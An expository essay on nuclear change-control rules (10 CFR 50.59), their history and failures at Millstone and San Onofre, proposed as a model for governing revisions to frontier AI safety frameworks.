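# Change control in licensed safety-critical industries as a model for revising AI safety frameworks

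## What change control is and what it protects

Change control is the set of rules for altering anything a regulator relied on when it judged an activity safe enough. The rules specify who may make a change, what test applies, and what record must be kept. Companies that run nuclear reactors, build aircraft or sell medical devices work under some form of it. After a regulator examines and approves a design or plan, the company may make some changes on its own authority. Other changes need prior approval, which means the regulator must consent before they take effect.

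A regulator approves a plant or product once, but it goes on changing for decades. An American reactor starts with a licence of up to 40 years, and each renewal can currently add up to 20 more, according to Power Magazine's July 2026 article *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In that time the operator will replace worn pumps, swap obsolete analogue controls for digital ones and rewrite its procedures many times.

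No regulator could review every proposed change. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the US rule on which reactor changes need prior approval, operators run about 475 quick checks of proposed changes per reactor each year. Nationally, these checks and the fuller evaluations that follow some of them total about 49,000 a year. Both figures are 2015 estimates by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"* (2016). Too much review can also make plants less safe. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, complained in its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) that operators had withdrawn some beneficial changes on learning that they would have to go through the licence amendment process. NEI had an obvious interest in lighter review,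 but NRC staff had conceded part of the point three years earlier. The NRC's *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (SECY-97-035, 1997) acknowledged that the process could be burdensome for changes with little real safety significance.

Reviewing no changes would save effort, but it would make the approval meaningless, because after enough years the plant would no longer match the description the regulator approved.

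The company sorts its own changes, and the regulator reviews those that might affect its reasons for granting the license. The company may make the rest without approval, provided they "do not erode the basis of the NRC's licensing decision", in the NRC paper's words. People still disagree about which changes should need review. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting reactor operators use risk calculations to justify more changes without prior approval, according to Power Magazine.

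### The safety basis

The safety basis (nuclear rules also call it the licensing basis) is the set of approved documents and analyses a regulator relied on when judging an activity safe enough. Nobody can tell whether a change weakens that basis unless it is written down, approved and current.

For a US reactor, the central document is the final safety analysis report, or FSAR. It describes the plant, sets out its operating limits and analyses what would happen in various accidents. It also covers the site, the division of responsibilities and emergency plans. NRC staff treat its tables, figures and drawings, as well as its text, as part of the plant's description. If a drawing shows two pumps and the operator removes one, the operator has changed the plant as described in the FSAR, even if the text never mentions the pumps.

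US operators must update the FSAR at least every two years so that it still describes the plant accurately. Between updates, the current rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), requires them to treat changes they have already evaluated as though the report included them. Otherwise, an operator could compare a new change with a description of the plant that was up to two years out of date.

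In the 1990s, the NRC learned that Millstone, a nuclear plant, had been refuelling a reactor in a way that its own safety analysis did not cover, and it investigated whether the problem was more widespread. NRC staff concluded that operators had not properly carried out the updating requirement and that the agency had not properly enforced it. Operators had modified their plants in response to new rules or safety issues, and some of those modifications may never have been added to the report. Later changes to the same equipment could then go untested, because a change to equipment the report did not describe could not make the report wrong. Some operators and NRC staff had trouble even locating the documents that recorded the basis. Some of the information the agency had relied on in its decisions was in documents that no change rule governed.

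Deleting material does similar damage faster. When a company deletes a paragraph from its safety basis, it also removes the control on whatever that paragraph described. In 1997 the staff held that operators could not remove material from the report just to tidy it up, but only if a change to the plant or its procedures had directly altered that material.

### From proposal to inspection

The steps of change control are much the same across industries, and they are easier to follow in an invented nursery school than in a reactor. The town council licensed the nursery for forty children based on a written plan. The plan puts the two-year-olds on the ground floor, marks two exits and includes the result of a timed drill in which everyone got out in under three minutes. The plan and the drill are the nursery's safety basis. The manager now wants to change a few things.

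The manager first checks whether the council's change rules apply, a step called applicability. A new cook's contract falls under employment law instead. An increase to fifty children goes straight to the council because the licence itself fixes the number at forty. Reactor operators make the same check. Their licences contain technical specifications, which are binding limits on operation that only a licence amendment can change. More specific regulations govern some of their other plans.

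The next step is screening, a quick check of whether the change affects the safety basis at all. Repainting a hallway does not, so it can go ahead without a full evaluation. NEI argues that a change with no effect on any safety function, or on the analyses behind it, cannot meet the criteria for prior approval, so evaluating it fully would waste effort. That reasoning is sound, but it means the process relies heavily on its quickest step.

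Suppose the manager also wants a row of coat cupboards along the corridor to the back exit. The cupboards would narrow a route that the plan describes, but a manager in a hurry might overlook this because the plan doesn't mention cupboards. Reactor operators have made this mistake. NRC inspectors found incomplete or hasty screening at a number of plants, and staff traced it to a misunderstanding of the rule's scope, such as the belief that only equipment named in the safety report counted. Changes that nobody recognises as changes don't get reviewed, which is partly why a company has to document its screening decisions. NRC staff did not see the same need to document decisions about applicability.

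The proposal to fit the cupboards therefore moves to evaluation, a written comparison with set criteria. Would the cupboards make an accident in the plan more likely, or its consequences worse? Could they cause an accident that the plan does not cover? The manager tapes the outline of the cupboards on the floor and repeats the drill. If the building still empties in under three minutes, and the answers to the other questions are also no, the nursery can fit the cupboards as a self-approved change. If the drill takes four minutes, the manager must get the council's consent before the carpenter starts.

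Whatever the manager finds, the reasoning goes into a file. The nursery periodically sends the council a summary of the changes it approved itself, and an inspector occasionally checks some of the files. For reactors, the eCFR text requires a written evaluation explaining why the operator concluded that it needed no amendment, and a summary report to the NRC at least every 24 months. Inspectors check a sample. These inspections are nearly the only outside check, because the NRC's commissioners approved a staff recommendation to stop reviewing the summary reports, effective October 2016. Agency managers told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that inspections would provide adequate oversight.

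Few changes reach the regulator for approval. At the rates NRC staff estimated, a site with one reactor would run about 4,750 screenings in ten years, carry out about 50 evaluations, and apply for roughly one licence amendment because of the evaluation criteria, in addition to any amendments to the technical specifications. Operators may seldom want to make changes that would disturb the safety basis, or may design their changes to stay within it. Or they may be too ready to conclude that they don't need permission. The totals are consistent with either explanation, and finding out which is true requires reading the files.

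### Who must review, and whether it is safe

In SECY-97-035, NRC staff called the evaluation rule a "regulatory threshold" that determines when a change needs the agency's approval, and explicitly distinguished it from a test of safety or acceptability. An operator must first satisfy itself that a change is safe by looking at regulations, engineering codes, the agency's guidance and the significance of the risk. It then determines whether the change needs approval. An operator that judges a change unsafe should drop it without submitting it to the regulator.

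Even a good change can therefore need approval. Suppose the nursery manager wants to replace the bolts on the exits with electronic locks that release when the fire alarm sounds. A fire engineer examines the locks and judges them safer than bolts, but they can also fail in a way that bolts cannot, such as staying shut in a power cut. The council approved a plan that did not include electronic locks, and it never considered this kind of failure, so it has to review the change before the locks are installed, even if they are safer.

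People worry less about the reverse case, in which a bad change passes the test, but they probably should worry about it more. Suppose the manager moves the first-aid box to an office that is locked every lunchtime. The change passes because the plan never specified where the box should be, and the move makes no accident in the plan more likely or worse on paper. The office is still a bad place for the box. Passing the test shows that the manager may decide alone, not that the decision is good. The earlier judgement of safety was supposed to catch a bad decision.

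In practice the two judgements overlap. Industry guidance from 1989, which NRC staff quoted with approval, separated them in the same way but added that the approval questions are so fundamental to safety that the two steps "are not independent". A change that makes an accident more likely needs approval and is also, other things being equal, a worse change. This overlap may be why the confusion lasted so long. The rule's wording added to the confusion, because until 1999 it called a change that needed approval an "unreviewed safety question", which suggested that the change was unsafe. The NRC dropped the term in its 1999 revision of the rule, *Changes, Tests, and Experiments*, to stop people mistaking a finding that a change needed approval for a finding about its safety.

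Testing whether a change disturbs what the regulator relied on is more practical than asking whether the change is safe. The safety question is broader, and a company that wants to make the change is not ideally placed to answer it alone. An inspector can check the answer to the narrower question against a document years later. However, change control protects an existing judgement and cannot improve on it. If the council was wrong to accept a three-minute drill, even a perfectly run system will hold the nursery to that standard.

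### AI safety frameworks

Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have published AI safety frameworks, which look something like a safety basis. A framework is the developer's policy on which capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covered twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the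 risk. Eleven of the policies cover security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and eight set conditions under which the company would halt development.

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but each developer defines its own thresholds. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for their own revision. In the survey's March 2025 edition, OpenAI's framework covered persuasion as a risk. By the December edition, OpenAI had a new version that no longer listed it. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change. But a reactor operator that wanted to drop a class of accident from its safety analysis would have to check the change against written criteria, keep its reasoning on file and perhaps wait for permission.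 OpenAI needed no regulator's consent for either version. The question is what a comparable test for revisions to AI safety frameworks would contain, and whether it could work where no regulator approved the framework in the first place.

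## 10 CFR 50.59, the US rule for reactor changes without prior approval

American reactor operators have approved some of their own changes since 1962, when regulators issued the first version of 10 CFR 50.59. Regulators revised its criteria in 1968, and the NRC rewrote them in 1999. Under the current version, an operator may make a change without prior approval if the change needs no amendment to the plant's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change.

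### What counts as a change

The NRC's definition of a change covers more than hardware. It includes any modification, addition or removal that affects what something in the plant is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. For example, the FSAR may contain a calculation showing that the emergency pumps deliver enough water. If an engineer redoes it with a different assumption about the water's temperature, the operator has changed the plant as the FSAR describes it, even though the pumps are the same.

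The rule also covers procedures, including the response times that an analysis assumes. If an accident analysis assumes that someone closes a valve within ten minutes, a new checklist that makes the job take twelve minutes is a change. The rule also applies to a test that would run equipment outside its design limits or in a way that doesn't match the FSAR's analyses.

The NRC's 1998 draft was even broader, treating every addition to the plant as a change. Commenters objected that even trivial additions would then need a full evaluation. The final definition covers an addition only if it affects a function or the evidence for that function, so someone has to judge whether a function is affected before anyone writes an evaluation. According to the NEI guidelines, maintenance and the temporary changes that go with it do not go through this step because a separate maintenance rule covers them.

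An operator can change the technical specifications only through a license amendment, however small or beneficial the change. For example, if a specification requires a monthly pump test and the operator wants to test every three months, it has to apply for an amendment, even if it can show that monthly testing wears the pump out.

Some modifications take months or years to install, and in 1998 companies asked whether they had to wait for approval before starting work. The NRC answered that an operator may install and test new equipment while its application is pending, as long as the installation and testing do not themselves break a specification or meet one of the criteria. The operator may not use the equipment until the NRC approves the change. If the NRC refuses, the operator has to alter the equipment or go without the benefit it hoped for.

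### The eight criteria

If a change does not require revising the technical specifications, the operator tests it against the eight criteria in paragraph (c)(2) of the rule. The operator needs a license amendment if the change would do any of the following:

| Criterion | Effect of the change | Is a small effect allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | An accident in the FSAR becomes more frequent | Yes, a minimal increase |
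| (ii) | Equipment important to safety becomes more likely to malfunction | Yes, a minimal increase |
| (iii) | An accident in the FSAR has worse consequences | Yes, a minimal increase |
| (iv) | A malfunction of equipment important to safety has worse consequences | Yes, a minimal increase |
| (v) | An accident of a type not in the FSAR becomes possible | No |
| (vi) | A malfunction with a result not in the FSAR becomes possible | No |
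| (vii) | The plant exceeds or alters a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | No |
| (viii) | The operator departs from a method of evaluation in the FSAR | Only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use |

Criteria (i) to (iv) cover accidents and malfunctions that the NRC has already considered. Frequency and consequences are separate tests, so an operator can't offset an increase in one with a decrease in the other. A change that halves the frequency of an accident but makes the accident noticeably worse still needs approval, even if the plant is safer overall.

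Criteria (v) and (vi) make no allowance for small effects because they deal with things the NRC has not considered. Suppose an operator replaces two analogue controllers with two digital ones that run the same software. Even if each new controller is more reliable than the one it replaces, a single software fault could now disable both at once. If the FSAR only analysed the loss of one controller at a time, losing both is a new result and the change needs approval.

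Criterion (vi) refers to a malfunction "with a different result", whereas before 1999 the rule referred to one "of a different type". A new pump might fail for a reason that the old pump never could, such as a bad circuit board. If the FSAR already covers the loss of that pump, the new cause doesn't trigger the criterion. The likelihood of failure still has to pass criterion (ii).

Criterion (vii) protects the physical barriers between the fuel and the public. NEI lists three: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the reactor's cooling system, and the containment. Each has limits, such as the highest pressure the containment is designed to take. A change may push the calculated pressure closer to that limit without triggering this criterion, but the operator needs prior approval to exceed the limit or change it.

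The operator must keep records of physical changes until the licence ends, but it can discard records of procedure changes and tests after five years. An inspector who wants to know why a plant rewrote a procedure ten years ago may therefore find no record of the evaluation.

### How small is minimal

The rule gives no number for a minimal increase. Operators take their working definition from the NEI guidelines, which the NRC endorses in Regulatory Guide 1.187. They can rely on qualitative assessment and engineering judgement for the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree about whether a new valve causes more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a leak.

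Consequences are easier to measure, because the NEI guidelines define them as radiation dose. An increase usually counts as more than minimal if it exceeds 10% of the gap between the dose the operator currently calculates and the regulatory limit.

Suppose the calculated dose from an accident is 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25 rem. The operator may approve a change that adds up to a tenth of the 15 rem gap, which would bring the dose to 11.5 rem. A change that raises it to 12 rem needs the NRC's consent, even though 12 rem is less than half the limit. An operator whose calculated dose is already 24 rem may add only 0.1 rem.

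The allowance shrinks as the plant approaches its limit, which seems right, since an error in the calculation would matter most there. The NRC accepted a plant with an accident dose of 10 rem and 15 rem to spare. An operator free to use all 15 rem could turn it into a very different plant without prior approval. Under the yardstick, the operator can use only a little of the gap, and the next change gets a slightly smaller allowance.

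### Why an operator may not choose a kinder calculation

All of this depends on the calculation that produced the 10 rem figure. Criterion (viii) exists because an operator could otherwise pass the other tests by changing the calculation instead of the plant.

Suppose the operator wants to make a change that would raise the calculated dose from 10 rem to 13. That is twice the permitted increase, so the change needs approval. Then an engineer finds a newer computer model, which puts the dose after the change at 9 rem. The dose now appears to fall from 10 rem to 9, and the change no longer seems to need approval. But the newer model would have given 7 rem for the plant before the change, so the change actually adds 2 rem under that model. The apparent fall comes entirely from switching models. Under the newer model, the gap to the limit is 18 rem and the permitted increase is 1.8 rem, so the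 change still needs approval.

NRC staff ruled out this kind of comparison in their 1997 guidance. The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, restates their position that the operator must use a valid method, such as one the NRC has already approved, and must use the same method for the plant before and after the change.

Criterion (viii) applies that principle to the methods themselves. If the operator keeps its method but alters an element of it, such as an input assumption built into it, the new results must be conservative or essentially the same. "Conservative" here means erring towards a worse predicted outcome, so a revision needs approval if it makes an unchanged plant look noticeably safer, but not if it makes the plant look more dangerous. If the operator replaces the method altogether, the NRC must already have approved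 the new one for the intended use.

The reason is that crude methods often have caution built into them, and the NRC relied on that caution when it granted the licence. In the nursery from the previous section, the council accepted a fire drill that took under three minutes. Suppose the manager starts timing with the children already lined up at the door. The drill now takes two minutes, so the manager seems to have a minute to spare for putting cupboards in the corridor, even though the children are no safer than before.

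The weakness of the criterion is that a new calculation can give less cautious results because it is more accurate. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that new methods would predict a plant's behaviour more accurately as knowledge and computing power grew. An operator with a more accurate model still has to apply before using it, unless the NRC has already approved it for the purpose. The commissioners accepted this drawback in 1999. They wanted to give operators "only a small degree of flexibility in methods" when the new results were less cautious.

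### Why the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999

Under the old rule, a change needed NRC approval if it involved an "unreviewed safety question". As the NRC quoted the rule in 1999, that meant a change for which the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", a new type of accident or malfunction "may be created", or a margin of safety "is reduced". None of these phrases sets a minimum. Read literally, the rule required a license amendment for almost any new part, because it could conceivably fail slightly more often than the old one.

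Not everyone read the rule literally, and operators applied its criteria inconsistently. Their disagreement with the NRC over what the words meant came into the open in 1996, when the discoveries at Millstone forced the agency to look closely at how plants were using the rule. Another problem was that the test for safety margins referred to the margin "as defined in the basis for any technical specification", so operators had to find the margin in their own plant's documents before they could tell whether they had reduced it.

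A strict test can also discourage improvements, though the evidence for this is suggestive but thin. When NEI complained about withdrawn changes, it gave no count and named no plant. It also said that operators had applied for amendments for many changes with little or no effect on the plant, but it called the rule effective at controlling changes. In 2026 the NRC similarly argued that criterion (viii) can discourage operators from adopting better analytical tools, and that operators and the agency both spend effort on amendments that end up improving the safety analysis. The NRC has less reason than the industry to exaggerate this problem, although it was arguing for its own proposal.

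The need for a license amendment could plausibly discourage useful changes, because applying takes money and time, while keeping the old equipment takes neither in the short term. But companies file no application for the changes they drop beforehand, so it is hard to count those changes or estimate how much good they would have done. The evidence supports setting the threshold for prior approval above zero, but it doesn't show how far above.

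The 1999 rule replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", and the test for safety margins with the criteria on barrier limits and methods of evaluation. The wording went through several versions, including a proposed one with seven criteria that an NRC staff paper (1999) describes. The final rule has eight. The US Department of Energy still uses the term "unreviewed safety question" for its own nuclear facilities.

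Most of the 60 commenters on the draft were from the industry, including 35 utilities with power reactors. Only six were individuals, and 40 of the 60 endorsed NEI's comments. A few thought the NRC could leave the rule unchanged and endorse NEI's guidance on how to apply it, but the NRC chose to put definitions into the rule itself. One commenter objected that every later change of interpretation would then require a formal rulemaking. That is inconvenient, but it also makes it harder for the NRC or the industry to change what a word means unnoticed.

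### The July 2026 proposal

The NRC now wants to loosen the rule in two places. Power Magazine reported that the changes are part of a 553-page package, which the agency drew up after President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations in May 2025. According to the NRC's slides of the same title, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the agency published the proposal on 16 July, took comments until 31 August and expected to issue a final rule in December 2026. The proposal was still pending in late October. In an announcement on 22 October, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the agency described a different rule, on test data from government demonstration reactors, as the first major change to reactor regulations it had finalised under the president's order.

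#### Using risk calculations

The first change would let operators use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase under criterion (i) or (ii) is minimal. Such an assessment models how a plant's equipment and operators might fail and how often those failures would combine into a serious accident. The NRC declined to allow this use in 1999 but left open the possibility of allowing it later. It has since used such models in other rules, including those on maintenance and fire protection.

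The model's two main outputs are core damage frequency, which is how often the reactor's core would be damaged, and large early release frequency, which is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early in an accident. Both are rates per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. The limits appear in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent expert panel that advises the NRC's commissioners.

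| Measure | Largest increase from the change | Cap on the plant's total |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | Less than 5×10⁻⁷ per reactor-year (one in 2 million) | Less than 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) |
| Large early release frequency | Less than 5×10⁻⁸ per reactor-year (one in 20 million) | Less than 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |

The route would be optional, so operators could keep using engineering judgement. They could take the route only if the NRC had accepted their model in an earlier application and the model fully covered the proposed change. The other six criteria would still apply.

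Criterion (i) concerns the frequency of each accident in the FSAR, while core damage frequency is a total for the whole plant. Suppose an accident happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the safety systems fail to protect the core in one of every 10,000 such accidents. The accident then contributes 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to core damage frequency. A change that doubles the accident's frequency would add another 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the permitted increase. It would be hard to call a doubling minimal under the present criterion, but the operator might be able to approve it under the new route.

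There is a good case for that result, because people who live near a plant presumably care much more about whether the core melts than about how often the backup systems have to work. But the conclusion depends on the accuracy of the one-in-10,000 figure, and the plant would rely on that figure twice as often. The committee raised concerns about the quality of the models, their uncertainty, and what happens when an operator updates a model after the NRC has accepted it, but thought that decades of peer review of the models for existing plants showed these concerns were manageable.

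#### Approving the process instead of the method

The second change concerns criterion (viii) and would let an operator adopt a new method of evaluation without prior approval if it did so under a programme the NRC had approved for "verification, validation and uncertainty quantification". Verification checks that a computer model solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the model's predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions might be. The new method would have to meet the programme's credibility standards. The NRC would require a process tailored to each method of evaluation and would not accept a single generic programme.

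The NRC would thus judge how a company decides which calculations to trust, and would leave some of the individual calculations to the company. It cites similar moves elsewhere, including the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the credibility of models. The committee said the approach was for models of low or medium risk.

The engineer in the earlier example compared 10 rem under one model with 9 rem under another. An approved programme would have prevented this only if it required the same model for both figures. But it could let the operator openly adopt the model that predicts lower doses, once the operator had shown that the model was credible. The NRC says the licensing basis would then focus on how the operator selects and applies methods, rather than on the specific method used and the caution built into it.

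That trade is reasonable if the old caution existed only because computers were weak. But some of that caution may have covered effects nobody had thought to model, and calculating the known effects more accurately does not replace that protection. A good programme would have to deliberately leave room for unknown effects.

The NRC expects the programme to be particularly useful for new reactor designs, whose developers could update their methods as they gather operating data. But the ACRS notes in its letter that these companies may struggle to use the programme because they lack that data. The committee also thought the draft guidance was written largely for existing plants.

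#### The committee's worry about guidance

The committee supported the package "at a high level" in its letter of 24 July. It also warned that such broad changes, made so quickly, could contradict one another, and that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally introduce weaknesses.

Its most specific concern about 10 CFR 50.59 was the part of the risk route that doesn't come from the model. An operator would have to show that a change preserves safety margins, the gaps between what the plant should experience and what would break it. The operator would also have to show that the change preserves defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to a release. The draft guidance is detailed about the risk figures, but on these two points it specifies little more than documentation and justification.

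Both judgements are largely qualitative. When an operator now uses a risk argument to support a licence amendment, NRC staff review those judgements before the change is made. Under the proposal, the operator would make them alone. The committee recommended that the staff focus on these judgements in early audits or inspections of self-approved changes, and revise the guidance if the results were poor.

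The worry seems well founded. An inspector can quickly check whether an increase is below 5×10⁻⁷. Margins and layers of protection exist for cases where the model behind that number is wrong, so thin guidance on them is a problem. Audits would help, but would find a poor judgement only after the operator had acted on it.

The committee may see fewer such questions. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, who had signed the July letter, welcomed the change.

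## Millstone and San Onofre, two failures of change control

Because American reactor operators decide for themselves which changes need prior approval, the NRC depends on them to keep accurate safety reports and make sound evaluations. At Millstone, in Connecticut, the operator didn't refuel the way its safety report described. At San Onofre, in California, the operator concluded that it could replace its steam generators without prior approval, and it closed the plant within a few years.

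### Early refuelling at Millstone

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, because radioactive material in it is still decaying. The rate of heating falls over the following hours and days. During a refuelling outage, workers move fuel from the reactor into a pool of water, and a cooling system carries the heat away. The longer they wait before moving the fuel, the less heat the system has to remove.

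The safety report for Millstone's Unit 1 covered two cases. In the normal case, workers moved part of the core into the pool after 150 hours, and the pool's own heat exchangers provided enough cooling. In the "abnormal" or "emergency" case, they moved the whole core after 250 hours, and cooling the pool also required the system that cooled the reactor during shutdowns.

The operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, often didn't wait that long. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999), it began moving the full core before 250 hours in ten outages between 1974 and 1991, and before 150 hours in seven of those. It wrote no evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59 for any of this. It also connected the shutdown cooling system to the pool for years without a written procedure.

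The pool never exceeded its temperature limit. But in most of these outages the fuel produced more heat than the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove, so the plant depended on a connection that its staff operated without instructions.

The NRC did not penalise Northeast for routinely moving the full core, even though the safety report called this abnormal. The agency could not conclude that "abnormal" committed the company to doing it rarely, so the word was too vague to enforce. Northeast had also told NRC staff about the practice in 1988, and the agency encouraged full-core offloads to reduce risk during shutdowns. The violation was moving the fuel sooner than the number of hours Northeast had committed to wait.

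### Why it took so long to come out

The company began looking into the early offloads in 1992 and reported the problem to the NRC in October 1993. But its report described a hypothetical offload that started at 150 hours and left out the dates of at least seven actual offloads that had started sooner. The NRC recorded a violation in 1994 without issuing a formal citation. It later concluded that it would have taken stronger action if it had known the extent of the problem.

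In July 1995 Northeast applied for a licence amendment to let it move the full core as normal practice. The next month, George Galatis and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC to refuse. Taylor (1996) told the NRC's commissioners in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* that the petitioners alleged the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years. The agency's Inspector General investigated, and the NRC's chairman asked why the agency hadn't caught the problem earlier.

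The NRC granted the amendment in November 1995, after assessing the plant's design and inspecting changes to its equipment and procedures. Northeast might therefore have obtained permission for routine full-core offloads years earlier. Unit 1 had shut down a few days before the amendment and never restarted.

The NRC had missed an earlier chance to catch the problem in 1988, when Northeast applied to store more fuel in the pool. Northeast supported its application with an analysis of the 150-hour and 250-hour cases. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether the plant really refuelled that way. The plant was moving its fuel sooner than the analysis assumed. This change went through prior approval, so the failure wasn't limited to changes the company approved itself.

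### The duty to keep the safety report current

The updating rule, 10 CFR 50.71(e), exists to prevent this kind of mismatch. Regular updates to the FSAR must cover changes to the plant and its procedures, as well as relevant new information and analyses that the operator has submitted to the NRC. The updates must be at least as detailed as the original report.

Northeast's own investigation found errors and omissions in the Unit 1 report. It also found that the company's updating process would not have kept the report accurate even if employees had followed it precisely, the NRC's acting executive director wrote in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997). The NRC shared the blame. One of its commissioners wrote in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Dicus, 1997) that the agency had failed to implement the updating rule "for reasons that remain unclear to me".

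An outdated safety analysis report can lead a careful engineer to the wrong answer. The NRC's *Policy and Procedure for Enforcement Actions; Departures From FSAR* (1996) gives an example. An operator properly removes a piece of equipment but forgets to delete it from the report. Later, someone evaluating another change sees the equipment in the report, counts on it to keep the plant safe, and concludes that the change doesn't need prior approval. Even if every step of the reasoning is correct, the evaluation isn't valid, because the report no longer describes the actual plant.

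The test may not apply at all to equipment that the report leaves out. This is more likely at older plants, because their reports are generally less detailed.

Keeping these reports current takes effort, and many errors in them don't matter. The NRC's example of a trivial error was a report that gave the wrong location for a sewer line. Dicus worried that demanding immediate compliance could distract from work more important to safety, and proposed giving operators two update cycles to catch up. That was a reasonable concession, but operators still need to check their reports, because they can't tell whether an error is trivial until they find it.

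### What the NRC did next

The NRC surveyed refuelling practices at every reactor site and told its inspectors to compare plants with their safety reports. Thompson reported many discrepancies at a number of plants, though the large majority had little safety significance. But inspectors found significant problems at Northeast's plants.

In October 1996 the NRC required all power reactor operators to explain how they kept their plants consistent with their approved designs. It then carried out about 70 inspections between January 1997 and August 1999. Travers reported in *Completion of Staff Followup Activities Related to Adequacy and Availability* (2000) that the inspected systems could generally perform their functions. But the inspections also led to serious enforcement actions against ten plants, including D. C. Cook, where the NRC found a systemic failure of design control.

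Millstone was neither representative of the industry nor unique. The inspections partly support both the industry's view that most discrepancies were harmless and the NRC's view that it had to look for the ones that weren't.

In December 1997 the agency proposed fining Northeast $2.1 million, its largest proposed penalty up to that point. The fine covered much more than refuelling:

| Violations at Millstone's three units | Proposed fine |
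|---|---|
| Inadequate engineering, including missing evaluations and outdated safety reports | $500,000 |
| Failure to find and correct problems | $1,000,000 |
| Breaches of technical specifications | $500,000 |
| Failures in quality assurance | $100,000 |

The largest part of the penalty was for failing to deal with problems, many of which the company's own staff had already identified. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997) describes managers who responded slowly to internal audits and a workplace that did not tolerate dissent. Some employees who raised concerns suffered discrimination. The NRC ordered Northeast to hire independent overseers for its corrective work and its handling of employees' concerns.

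The 1999 notice about early refuelling carried no additional fine. The five-year limit on penalties had expired for three of the four violations. Northeast had waived the limit for the fourth, but the NRC still chose not to fine the company, partly because it had replaced its management and kept all three reactors shut for about two years. In a separate criminal case, Northeast Utilities and its nuclear subsidiary admitted breaking safety and environmental laws between 1992 and 1996 and agreed to a $10 million settlement, according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*.

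### New steam generators at San Onofre

A steam generator uses heat from a reactor to make the steam that drives its turbine. Radioactive water flows through thousands of thin metal tubes and boils the clean water around them. The tube walls keep the two apart, so a leaking tube can let radioactive material out of the reactor's cooling system.

San Onofre's operator, Southern California Edison, installed replacement generators in its two working reactors in 2009–2011. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, changed the design. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than before, made of an alloy that resists corrosion better. The designers made room for more tubes by removing a column that had supported the centre of the old generators, and they changed the structures that held the tubes in place.

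Edison evaluated the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59 and concluded that the new design needed no licence amendment. It did apply to amend technical specifications that the replacement affected, but it did not submit the whole design to the NRC for approval.

NRC inspectors looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 during an inspection of plant modifications and self-approved changes. Their branch chief, who was filling the post for three months, later told the Inspector General's investigators that he hadn't worked with the inspectors on the inspection's scope or overseen their visit. He would have looked at their results afterwards.

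In January 2012 a tube leaked in Unit 3, after the unit had run for the equivalent of about one year at full power. Inspectors found unusual wear in both units, with damage to hundreds of tubes. The NRC sent a special team in March, and in July it reported flaws in the generators' design, according to the CPUC, California's utilities regulator. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow around the tubes. The flow made tubes vibrate and wear against their supports and one another. Neither reactor restarted, and Edison announced in June 2013 that it would retire the plant.

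### Did Edison need an amendment?

The NRC's special team found that Edison had appropriately reviewed the major design changes under 10 CFR 50.59, and that such changes were common in replacement generators, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. A replacement that meets none of the eight criteria doesn't need approval merely because its internal design is different.

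Public interest groups and members of Congress questioned whether this replacement passed that test. The special team left open whether Edison had departed from approved methods of evaluation by using different computer programs for some structural calculations. Such a departure can require an amendment even when the new equipment is sound.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined the need for an amendment and the agency's oversight. According to KPBS, a San Diego broadcaster, the Inspector General concluded that the 2009 inspectors had missed shortcomings in the evaluation. One NRC official told investigators that two people could read the same material and reach different conclusions. If so, it is hard to call the need for an amendment obvious, but that room for disagreement is also a reason to worry about leaving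 the decision to the company that wants the change.

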